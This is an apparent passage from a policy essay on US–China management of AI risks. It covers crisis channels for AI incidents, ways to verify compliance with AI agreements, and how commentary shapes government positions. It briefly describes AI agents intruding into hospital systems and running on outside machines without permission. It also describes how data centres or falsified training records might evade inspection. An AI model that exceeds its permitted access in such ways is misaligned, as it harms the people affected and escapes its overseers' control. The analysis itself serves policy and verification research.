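Washington doesn't learn of the incident until hour 15 because a company decides when to call, not because of diplomacy. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, sees this dependence on companies as the main difference from nuclear weapons, which governments hold themselves. Some recent intrusions by AI models became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless states also regulate the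 companies. That goes too far, because Beijing's question at hour 7 would help without any new law. But requiring laboratories to tell their own government within an hour or two would probably improve the channel more than anything in its text.

### The Moscow link and the lines to Beijing

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent urgent messages home through a Western Union messenger. Ruhl recounts that the ambassador could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. In 1963, a hotline replaced this system with a direct text link between the capitals, which operators tested every hour.

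The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. An AI warning would similarly explain an alarming event that the other side could already see.

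The United States and China have had a line between their presidents since 1998, a defence telephone link since 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime since 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) finds that Beijing readily negotiates such lines but rarely uses them in a crisis.

| Event | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the *Liberty*, 1967 | Johnson explained the American flights to Moscow | The line was in constant use, and Moscow needed to know |
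| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days | Beijing was angry and had not settled its response |
| Collision of American and Chinese military aircraft, 2001 | China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador | Officials could not speak before their leaders decided |
| Chinese fear of an American attack, 2020 | General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart by defence telephone | Beijing wanted reassurance, and Track II talks had passed on its fears |
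| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, 2023 | China's defence minister refused the US defence secretary's call | Beijing stood accused and had little to gain by answering |

After refusing the call about the balloon, the Chinese defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Freeman and McFarland give two deeper reasons for refusing such calls. Chinese leaders suspect that crisis lines act as "seatbelts for speeders", encouraging American ships and aircraft to operate near China by making it safer. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick, reassuring call would undermine.

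The suspicion about speeding is weaker for AI accidents, because Beijing has no reason to think that Washington wants American laboratories to lose control of their agents. The wish for leverage is a bigger problem, because Beijing could gain a good deal by publicly accusing the United States of attacking hospitals. Judging by the record, China is most likely to answer when it fears something and the caller has more information about it, as in 2020, and least likely when the caller has a complaint, as in 2023. That supports Elmgren and Koh's rule that the channel should not carry accusations.

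A duty to report also has a precedent. The Soviet Union stayed silent about the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 until Sweden detected the radiation. A convention adopted that September requires governments to give prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and both the United States and China have joined it. But other countries can soon trace radiation to an unreported accident, while they may never be able to trace an AI agent to its laboratory.

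### Objections and design choices

A government can lie over a hotline. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested to Leonid Brezhnev over the hotline to Moscow. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called "obviously false". An attacker could likewise report a deliberate intrusion as an accident to buy time. The best protection is for both sides to agree that a report never obliges the recipient to relax its defences. If a government were caught lying, the other side would also not believe its next warning, even if that warning were true.

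Reports can also expose weaknesses, so the first one should include only which systems are affected, when the incident began, whether it is over and what the recipient should do now. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal for such a system between the two countries, would require more, including a description of the model, the nature of the failure and the planned follow-up, all within 48 hours. That level of detail and that deadline would suit a second report. In the hospital case, a first report after 48 hours would arrive long after the leaders in Beijing had begun discussing a response. The existing defence telephone link is no faster, since calls need 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh.

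A harder objection to answer is that a channel can substitute for real limits, because both governments can cite it as proof that they are acting while the laboratories carry on as before. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel would change little about the competition and that it left out the private sector. But it isn't clear that the channel displaces stricter limits, because neither government was close to accepting them. Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear test ban less than seven weeks after they agreed on the hotline, so the hotline clearly didn't prevent the treaty, though it may not have caused it.

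#### Thresholds

*Incident reporting* suggests a measurable trigger, the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. A victim can apply this easily, but the country the agent came from often cannot see the damage. That country needs its own trigger, such as a laboratory's discovery that an agent has been running on outside systems without permission and may have reached the other country. In the hospital case, Beijing's trigger would be met at about hour 4 and the laboratory's at hour 11. The incident with the Chinese ship would meet neither trigger, and the two governments should say openly that they are excluding such military near misses.

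#### Technical staff

The people on duty need some authority and enough technical skill to read an agent's logs and judge whether a shutdown has worked. MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations to the wider AI talks to pair senior officials with technical experts, and the channel needs the same mix. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text line with a button for acknowledging receipt. A junior Chinese official could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to a reply. In the hospital case, Washington would at least know that somebody in Beijing had the logs.

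#### Regular tests

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are a good model for keeping a line in use. Al-Sayed describes them as a round-the-clock connection for notices under arms control agreements. The notices follow a set format, and the routine traffic keeps the staff in practice. The United States and China have no comparable arms control traffic, so they would have to create some. Weekly test messages, a joint exercise twice a year, and exchanges about flaws that companies had already fixed would be enough to start with. Beijing might suspend the tests during a quarrel, but Washington would then know the line was down before needing to use it.

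#### No admission of fault

The 1971 agreement covered "unexplained" incidents, so a government could report one before it knew the cause. An AI agreement should do the same and add that a report is not an admission of responsibility. The recipient would promise not to publish the report or use it to justify sanctions. *Incident reporting* expects the system to be most feasible if reporting is voluntary, confidential and does not lead to punishment.

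Confidentiality could also protect a careless laboratory, as Al-Sayed fears. The promise should therefore bind only the government that receives the report. Washington would remain free to punish the American laboratory, and Beijing could still demand compensation for the hospitals using evidence it had gathered itself.

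## Checking whether the other side complies

A government gives up very little by reporting its AI accidents. If it agrees to hold back a model or a weapon, it gives up more and will want verification, a way to check whether the other side is keeping the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on verification.

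### How likely detection has to be

Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as the expected loss from cheating exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a government gains G if it breaks an agreement undetected, and loses K, through sanctions or the collapse of the deal for example, if the other side catches it. If p is the chance of detection, the government's expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pK, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + K). With G = 6 and K = 24, the government should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above 6/30, or 20%.

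Weak checks can add up over time. A check with a 5% chance of exposing a hidden project each year has a 23% chance of exposing it within five years (1 − 0.95⁵). That would be enough here if the project took five years to produce results, but a hacking campaign can produce them in weeks.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If K were only 1.5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking had this weakness because it provided for no penalties. Where a government gains nothing by cheating, the other side hardly needs to check. This may be true of rules on who gets help with viruses.

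### What each side can see for itself

A government can find large data centres, trace most advanced chips and examine anything a company releases to the public, all without the other side's permission.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, because AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment, so the site stands out. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundredth fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

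This method already works, within limits. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the 10-megawatt threshold applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power, though the larger amount would be difficult.

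*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares ways to hide a data centre. One on the seabed would be hard to spot once it was running, but satellites would probably detect the ships that built it. One in a mine would be easier to maintain. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be the easiest option, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention.

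Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which, unlike offices, draw a large, steady load day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. Utilities hold the records, so a foreign government would have to get them through cooperation or spying.

Another approach is to use chip records to trace where the chips went. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about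 a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough but high upper limit on the size of a secret data centre.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or who is using it. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Satellite images of China would not have shown this. When IFP wrote, an official chip registry and a legal requirement for chips to confirm their own location were still proposals. Beijing would probably resist the location requirement. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

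Public releases are the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, and can then test them. Testers can also buy accounts on the other country's online services and see whether the models refuse dangerous requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest company might recognise the testers from their prompts or internet addresses and give them a more careful model. Buying the accounts through ordinary customers would make the testers harder to recognise.

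### What requires the other side's cooperation

An outsider who finds a data centre cannot tell from that alone whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The inspecting side needs some access before it can confirm the size of a training run, the results of a test or the safeguards on an unreleased model.

Physical inspection, the oldest method, lets inspectors count chips, see how they are connected and confirm that a machine is switched off. They cannot tell by looking what a running machine is computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. They are right, but the access would have to be extensive. IFP concludes that a reliable agreement reached today would probably require large-scale inspections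 or the closure of data centres.

The United States and China already accept routine inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both joined in 1997. The convention also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member has ever done so, even when openly accusing another of cheating. A right to inspect data centres on demand might go unused for the same reasons: the accuser could be wrong and could expect a demand in return.

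#### Confirming a computation without revealing it

Researchers want to replace some of this access with devices that check what chips are doing and report only whether it matches what the owner declared. One design would check a training run roughly as follows.

1. The developer records the code, the data and saved copies of the model at many points during training. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them.
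2. Taps on the cables between the chips record fingerprints of the traffic, so that the developer cannot invent a different history later.
3. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random. A small cluster of computers that both sides guard repeats them.
4. The cluster compares its results with the recorded ones and tells the inspectors only whether they match.
5. Power meters measure how much work the data centre did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of it, the developer has to explain the rest.

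Because the third step picks stretches at random, only a few need to be repeated. If 5% of the stretches were false, repeating five would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one false stretch, which is enough to deter cheating in the example with a 20% threshold. But a cheat who needed to falsify only a tiny part of the run would probably escape detection.

The method has technical problems too. Running the same program twice on AI chips often gives slightly different results, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The comparison has to allow for these small differences, so a cheat can try to hide a change among them. Someone also has to build taps and meters that both governments trust. Features inside the chips could record their use more exactly, and Nvidia already sells some chips with related security functions, but the Chinese side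 would then have to trust an American supplier.

IFP found in August that no technology for checking compliance was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on it. The pilots are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which repeats computations using network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running another, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies have an interest in sounding hopeful, but publishing the results of attacks is the right way to find out whether the devices work.

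A related idea is to have an AI system inspect the other side's files, give a one-line answer such as "no breach", and then erase its memory. This would protect secrets well if it worked, but both governments would have to trust the same AI system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper, whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, also discusses how the two countries could develop these checks in ways both would trust. The countries may need to develop them jointly, because neither government is likely to let the other install a sealed device of unknown design in its best data centre.

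Even a perfect device would confirm only compliance with the rule it was built to check. For example, it might prove that a company trained a model without certain virology papers, but not that the model is useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

### What people can reveal

A large AI project needs engineers, managers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The others are the features inside chips, the network taps and the power meters. They design each layer to work without the rest, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

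Methods that rely on people need little new technology, so they could start first. In an interview programme, inspectors would question engineers separately about the same project and look for contradictions. A whistleblower programme would give staff a confidential way to report a breach, and perhaps a reward or a safe place to live.

It is hard to know how well whistleblowing would work in practice. Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state AI project could be prosecuted for espionage, and so could an American who disclosed a classified one. The agreement would have to require each government to protect people who reported violations to the inspectors, which would be a demanding commitment for both. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other government's consent,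 but they can seldom show it to anyone else.

### When to act on an alarm

All of these methods will sometimes give false alarms. Suppose one period in ten contains a violation, and a test catches 90% of violations but also gives an alarm in 5% of the periods without a violation. Over 1,000 periods, the test would catch 90 of the 100 violations and give 45 false alarms in the other 900 periods. So 90 of its 135 alarms, or two in three, would be correct.

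That is good enough to justify a private question but not sanctions. If a second test were equally accurate and independent of the first, both would give an alarm in 81 of the 100 periods with a violation (100 × 0.9 × 0.9) and in about two of the 900 without one (900 × 0.05 × 0.05). A double alarm would be right about 97% of the time. Requiring both alarms would lower the chance of catching a violation from 90% to 81%, still far more than the 20% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

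The second test helps this much only if it fails for different reasons than the first. An infrared satellite and a record of electricity use could both mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a data centre, because both respond to high power use. An engineer's testimony would add more than a second test of this kind. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. If only one period in 100 contained a violation, an alarm from one test would be correct 15% of the time, and alarms from both tests would be correct 77% of the time.

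Washington and Beijing should agree in advance on how to respond to the first sign of a possible violation, such as by requesting an explanation within a set number of days. Otherwise, a suspicious government may treat one doubtful reading as proof, while a government that wants good relations may ignore strong evidence.

### Nuclear software and secret helpers

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". In past arms control, he notes, each side could use satellites to watch the other build submarines and missile silos and test its missiles. But work on AI happens indoors, and most of it is civilian. Inspectors who got inside would learn little, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined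 government could easily disguise what the code is for.

Devices for confirming a computation are designed for data centres with thousands of chips, whose owners would declare what they were running, but a military program that sorts radar signals might need only a few machines. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing largely outside their scope, and note that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Neither army would let the other fit taps to its nuclear command network, and either could change the software after the inspectors had left.

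The two countries' promises on human control are even harder to check than Lin's argument suggests, because they are about people as well as code. Even a perfect record of the software could show only that an officer pressed "approve", not whether the officer had thought about it.

Secret help to a proxy is similarly hard to detect. A government could give a hacking group a copy of a model on a drive, and only a few officials would need to know. Chips that blocked the model from running outside approved sites might prevent this in principle, but the government that wanted to help the hackers would also be responsible for installing them.

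Lin thinks each government can still restrict its own riskiest uses of AI without knowing what the other is doing. Lin also calls public commitments to human control "useful and helpful", though too vague, so on this view a promise may be worth making even if nobody can check it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best-known test of that view is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

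The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a part of the programme set up soon afterwards, looked from outside like a network of civilian drug and vaccine institutes. By most estimates the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and it prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak was a strong hint to other countries that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible for years. Independent evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American leaders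 pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

So for about 17 years after the convention took effect in 1975, the promise failed to restrain the government that most wanted to break it. This was partly because the chance of exposure in any one year was low and the penalty turned out to be low too. By 1989, Western governments wanted good relations with Gorbachev, so they kept the matter quiet. The promise also failed to reassure Soviet officials. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that they had assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

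The convention still did some good. It forced the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, and a country cannot openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. It gave London and Washington a clear rule to cite once they had evidence. No government today claims a right to biological weapons, which probably discourages some from considering them.

The United States lost little by keeping its word while the Soviet Union cheated. Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. This suggests that, on AI, a government should accept a promise it cannot check only if it would be content to keep its own side while the other cheated. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches easily meets that test, but a promise to stay out of each other's power grids does not, because the country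 that kept it would give up a threat that its rival still held.

### Which check suits which limit

Much of the technical work on verification is meant for a far more ambitious agreement than any Washington and Beijing have discussed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that draft would require monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, more than 600 times smaller than satellites can reliably find. Such an agreement would depend on gathering the chips into known sites at the start, because nobody could reliably find them later.

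Limits on misuse need different checks, and several of them could begin now.

| Limit | How the other side could check | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or banning the release of some open weights | Watch for publication and test what appears | Yes, but private copies would escape |
| Refusing a list of dangerous requests | Try the requests through ordinary accounts | Yes |
| Testing models before release | Repeat the tests on open models; use sealed computers for closed ones | Yes for open models; research for closed ones |
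| Screening DNA orders | Place disguised test orders | Yes, with permission |
| Capping the size of training runs | Satellites, chip records and inspectors, with computation checks later | Partly |
| Reporting AI incidents | Compare the report with the victim's own evidence | Only after the harm |
| Sparing hospitals and power grids from attack | Trace intrusions to their source | Partly, and slowly |
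| Keeping models from proxy groups | Defectors and intelligence | Hardly |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Intelligence on command procedures | Hardly |

Test purchases are cheap and can reveal a lot. In an FBI-approved experiment in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. The two governments could let a few named laboratories run similar tests in both countries, and tell each other's police beforehand so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

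IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures before either side needs them. As a modest first exercise, testers in both countries could run the same harmless test on one Chinese and one American open-weight model and compare their scores. If they could not agree on the results with full access to the models, they would have little hope of agreeing when they could reach a model only through a sealed device.

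## How public commentary affects government positions

Think tanks, professors and newspaper columnists have proposed many of the limits and checks that the US and Chinese governments could adopt. The two governments have taken up only a few of these ideas. The influence of this commentary is hard to judge, because officials seldom say where they found an idea and writers have an incentive to claim credit.

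### Four routes and how to test them

Public commentary can supply an idea that officials adopt, make a position politically safer or riskier for a leader, or show the other government what might be acceptable. Officials can also plant commentary to deliver a government's message under someone else's name. One article may do several of these things, but each leaves different evidence.

| Route | Evidence that would show it |
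|---|---|
| Supplying an idea | Memos or drafts that cite the article, or an unusual detail that appears first in the article and later in the policy |
| Changing the political cost | A leader who changes course after a public reaction, or aides who say they feared one |
| Signalling to the other government | Officials on the other side who cite the article or adjust their offer |
| Carrying a planted message | Instructions to editors, identical wording in several outlets, or facts that only insiders knew |

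When a column agrees with a later policy, that is weak evidence that the column influenced it. The columnist and the officials may have reacted to the same event, or the columnist may have heard the idea from officials. The political scientist Lance Bennett found that the range of opinion in The New York Times on American policy toward Nicaragua in the 1980s tended to follow the debate in Congress.

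People also remember the proposals that came true more than those that did not. Before the September 2026 summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed five outcomes. Two of them, an "AI red phone" and a working group with a set meeting date, resemble what the governments announced. But the governments did not define a "genuine security threat" from AI, declare research on controlling AI a public good, or issue a joint presidential statement on the subject.

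If ten measures were under discussion and the governments chose two, a list of five picked at random would include at least one of the two 78% of the time and both 22% of the time. Authors would do better than chance even if they influenced no one, because they propose measures that look achievable.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best case for influence concerns the 2024 Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026). Brookings has claimed that five years of these discussions laid "the groundwork" for the statement.

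The expert talks originated at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, when Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired a centre at Tsinghua, according to participants' accounts in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said the aim was to prevent misunderstandings during an arms race. The founders also hoped that rules agreed by the two leading powers would spread to other countries, as they thought nuclear norms had. The experts discussed how AI systems identify targets and comply with international law, and they published a shared glossary in August 2024.

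Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said participants in the dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that the presidents then "endorsed this principle". The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the presidents. There were also personal connections, since Tarun Chhabra, who led the American officials in Geneva in 2024, had once been a Brookings fellow. But neither Kahl nor the Brookings article cites a memo, a draft or an official to show that the idea came from the dialogue.

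The US government did not need Brookings to suggest the idea, and Brookings may well have got it from the government. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, published when Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy, already promised to keep a human in the loop. Twelve days before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment.

The dialogue could have helped more by finding out whether Beijing would agree. In Brookings' podcast from Geneva, R. David Edelman said that Track II talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for that much discussion. The best evidence would be a Chinese official's account of how the Lima wording was approved, but none has been published. Xiao Qian of CISS made the more modest claim that the talks had built understanding and trust among the experts themselves.

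Some evidence also points against a large effect. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, called the official Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The experts had been meeting for more than four years by then, but whatever they had learned about each other had not reached the officials in a form that helped them prepare.

### Adler's comparison with nuclear arms control

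Emanuel Adler's 1992 study *The Emergence of Cooperation* describes a better-documented case. Around 1960, a group of American scientists and strategists argued that each superpower would be safer if neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so missile defences could be dangerous. John F. Kennedy brought several of them into government. Americans then spent years explaining this theory of nuclear stability to Soviet scientists and officials, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

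Adler did not claim that experts did this alone. Politicians chose the ideas that suited them, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons for signing, including the cost of an arms race. But the American argument that defending one's own cities could be harmful was surprising enough that its spread could be traced. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it in 1967. Moscow accepted limits on such defences five years later, which was fairly good evidence that the argument had influenced Soviet thinking.

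Human control of nuclear launches is a poor test of whether experts influence governments, because each leader would probably have wanted it anyway. A better test would be a less obvious idea, such as a rule that AI analysis of the same satellite data does not count as a second source of warning. If experts from both countries developed that rule and both armies later adopted it, the experts' influence would be much easier to believe.

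Adler's experts took their theory into government, while Kahl joined the dialogue after leaving government. Former officials understand what their old colleagues can accept, but they may bring more policy from government into the dialogue than they take back.

### Kissinger, Friedman and a small circle of authors

In July 2023 Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing and met Xi. China's defence minister also received him, weeks after refusing to meet the American defence secretary. The White House said it regretted that a private citizen could see the minister when American officials could not. Beijing showed through the visit that it would talk to Americans it considered friendly.

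The effect of Kissinger's visit on AI policy is much less clear. In October he and Graham Allison publicly urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI, and the two leaders did so a month later at their Woodside summit. But officials were already preparing the summit, and both countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at a British conference two weeks before it. Neither government created the advisory group of scientists that Kissinger and Allison wanted. Kissinger may have made the subject seem more respectable to Xi, but China's published account of their meeting was mostly about US–China relations in general.

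Neither government has proposed a "trust adjudicator" inside every AI product, an idea of Craig Mundie's that Thomas Friedman described in a 2025 column. The idea is so distinctive that the column would have been the obvious source of any such proposal, which makes the influence of Friedman's columns easier to judge.

The New York Times published the second column about a week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The reprint, *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR*, warned that "time is up on AI's cyberattacking powers". After the summit, Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors, which was close to the column's argument. However, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) had reported on 4 May that Bessent was already suggesting AI might be on the agenda. Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model the month before, which gave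 columnists and officials the same reason to worry.

Friedman wrote that he and Mundie were addressing "anti-China hawks in Washington and anti-America hawks in Beijing". Columns by people who already favour cooperation are unlikely to protect a president from hawks, and a hawk who changes his mind is more useful. In July 2026 NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* treated remarks by Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a reputation as a China hawk, as a sign that opinion was shifting. The Wire China recounts that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported chip controls in The Washington Post in 2023 but argued in The New York Times in 2026 that they had failed. The administration still tightened the controls that November.

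The number of prominent supporters can also be misleading, because several of them belong to the same small circle. Mundie wrote a book on AI with Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, and he advises Friedman on AI. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Kissinger co-wrote the 2023 proposal with Allison.

### Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the AI industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump answered the next day in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", though he also said "we can put guardrails", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On 14 September he called the risks a hoax, said he would be a sufficient guardrail himself, and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press'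 *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026).

Trump's officials were discussing AI with China in New York six days later. On the day he met Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September. The next day Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

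Trump sounded different on 8 November, when he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he warned against robust regulation that would stifle the AI industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). He also said that day that AI had harmful elements that needed to be managed carefully (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

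AI incidents do not explain the softer tone in November, because the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were already public when Trump called the risks a hoax. Pressure from industry leaders seems, if anything, to have annoyed him at first.

Public opinion had not suddenly turned either. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 19% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 15 and 16 September approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults in an AP-NORC poll later that month disapproved of his handling of AI. The two disapproval figures are not directly comparable, because 29% of respondents in the first poll were unsure.

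The election is a better explanation. The Republicans lost both the House and the Senate five days before the CBS interview aired, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), so Trump would soon need Democratic votes for any law on AI. But AI may have had little to do with the defeat, since Republicans had a small edge over Democrats on AI in a September New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026).

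His position also changed less than it appears from the headlines. He accepted the possibility of guardrails on 13 September, and in both September and November he argued that they must not cause the United States to lose its lead. In Shenzhen he rejected global rules, which is compatible with a US safeguard or a bilateral understanding with Beijing.

Trump's public remarks in September would have badly misled Chinese officials if they had relied on them. Roytburg (2026) noticed the gap between his remarks and the US position at the time, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The texts his officials negotiate are probably a better guide to what the United States will accept, although Trump can still overrule them.

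### Reading Chinese commentary

China's main newspapers and broadcasters belong to the Communist Party or the state, but not every article in them is a message from Xi. A Foreign Ministry statement has more authority than an unsigned editorial in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, and the editorial has more than an interview with a professor. In a 2013 study of Chinese warnings before the use of force, Paul Godwin and Alice Miller found that official statements and press commentary often moved up such a hierarchy as a crisis grew.

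Later events can show whether a lower-ranking outlet had inside information. On 1 May 2025, during the tariff dispute, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian reported that Washington had approached Beijing about talks. The Commerce Ministry confirmed the approach the next day. Before the New York talks of September 2026, the same account warned that AI discussions might become a form of containment, and its earlier report gives that warning some weight. The warning may have been an opening position, and it did not mean that Beijing would refuse to talk.

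Scholars close to the government can publicly suggest details that officials are not ready to endorse. On 24 September, a few hours before Trump and Xi held talks, China Daily published suggestions from Sun Chenghao and Zhou Bo of CISS. Sun wanted the two countries to name the responsible departments and decide which incidents would require notification. Zhou suggested a mechanism for AI crises, with clear conditions for using it. According to Lü Ningsi, the Americans had proposed a notification mechanism four days earlier. A state newspaper would probably not have printed the idea that evening if Beijing had meant to reject it.

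The published agreement includes neither the named departments nor the conditions. The article does not show whether the scholars wanted more than their government did, or whether Beijing had asked for these details and failed to get them. The article was also written in English, mainly for foreigners, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials were telling one another.

Chinese scholars can disagree in public about matters the leadership has not settled. Lawyers and engineers have argued openly about how far to restrict open-weight models. A Tsinghua CISS podcast about the summit covered the misuse of AI by non-state actors and whether distillation was a technical tool or a "political ladder". Criticizing Washington is even safer. On the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, Xiao (2026) objected to the American language of "winning the AI race" in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation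 Still Matters*.

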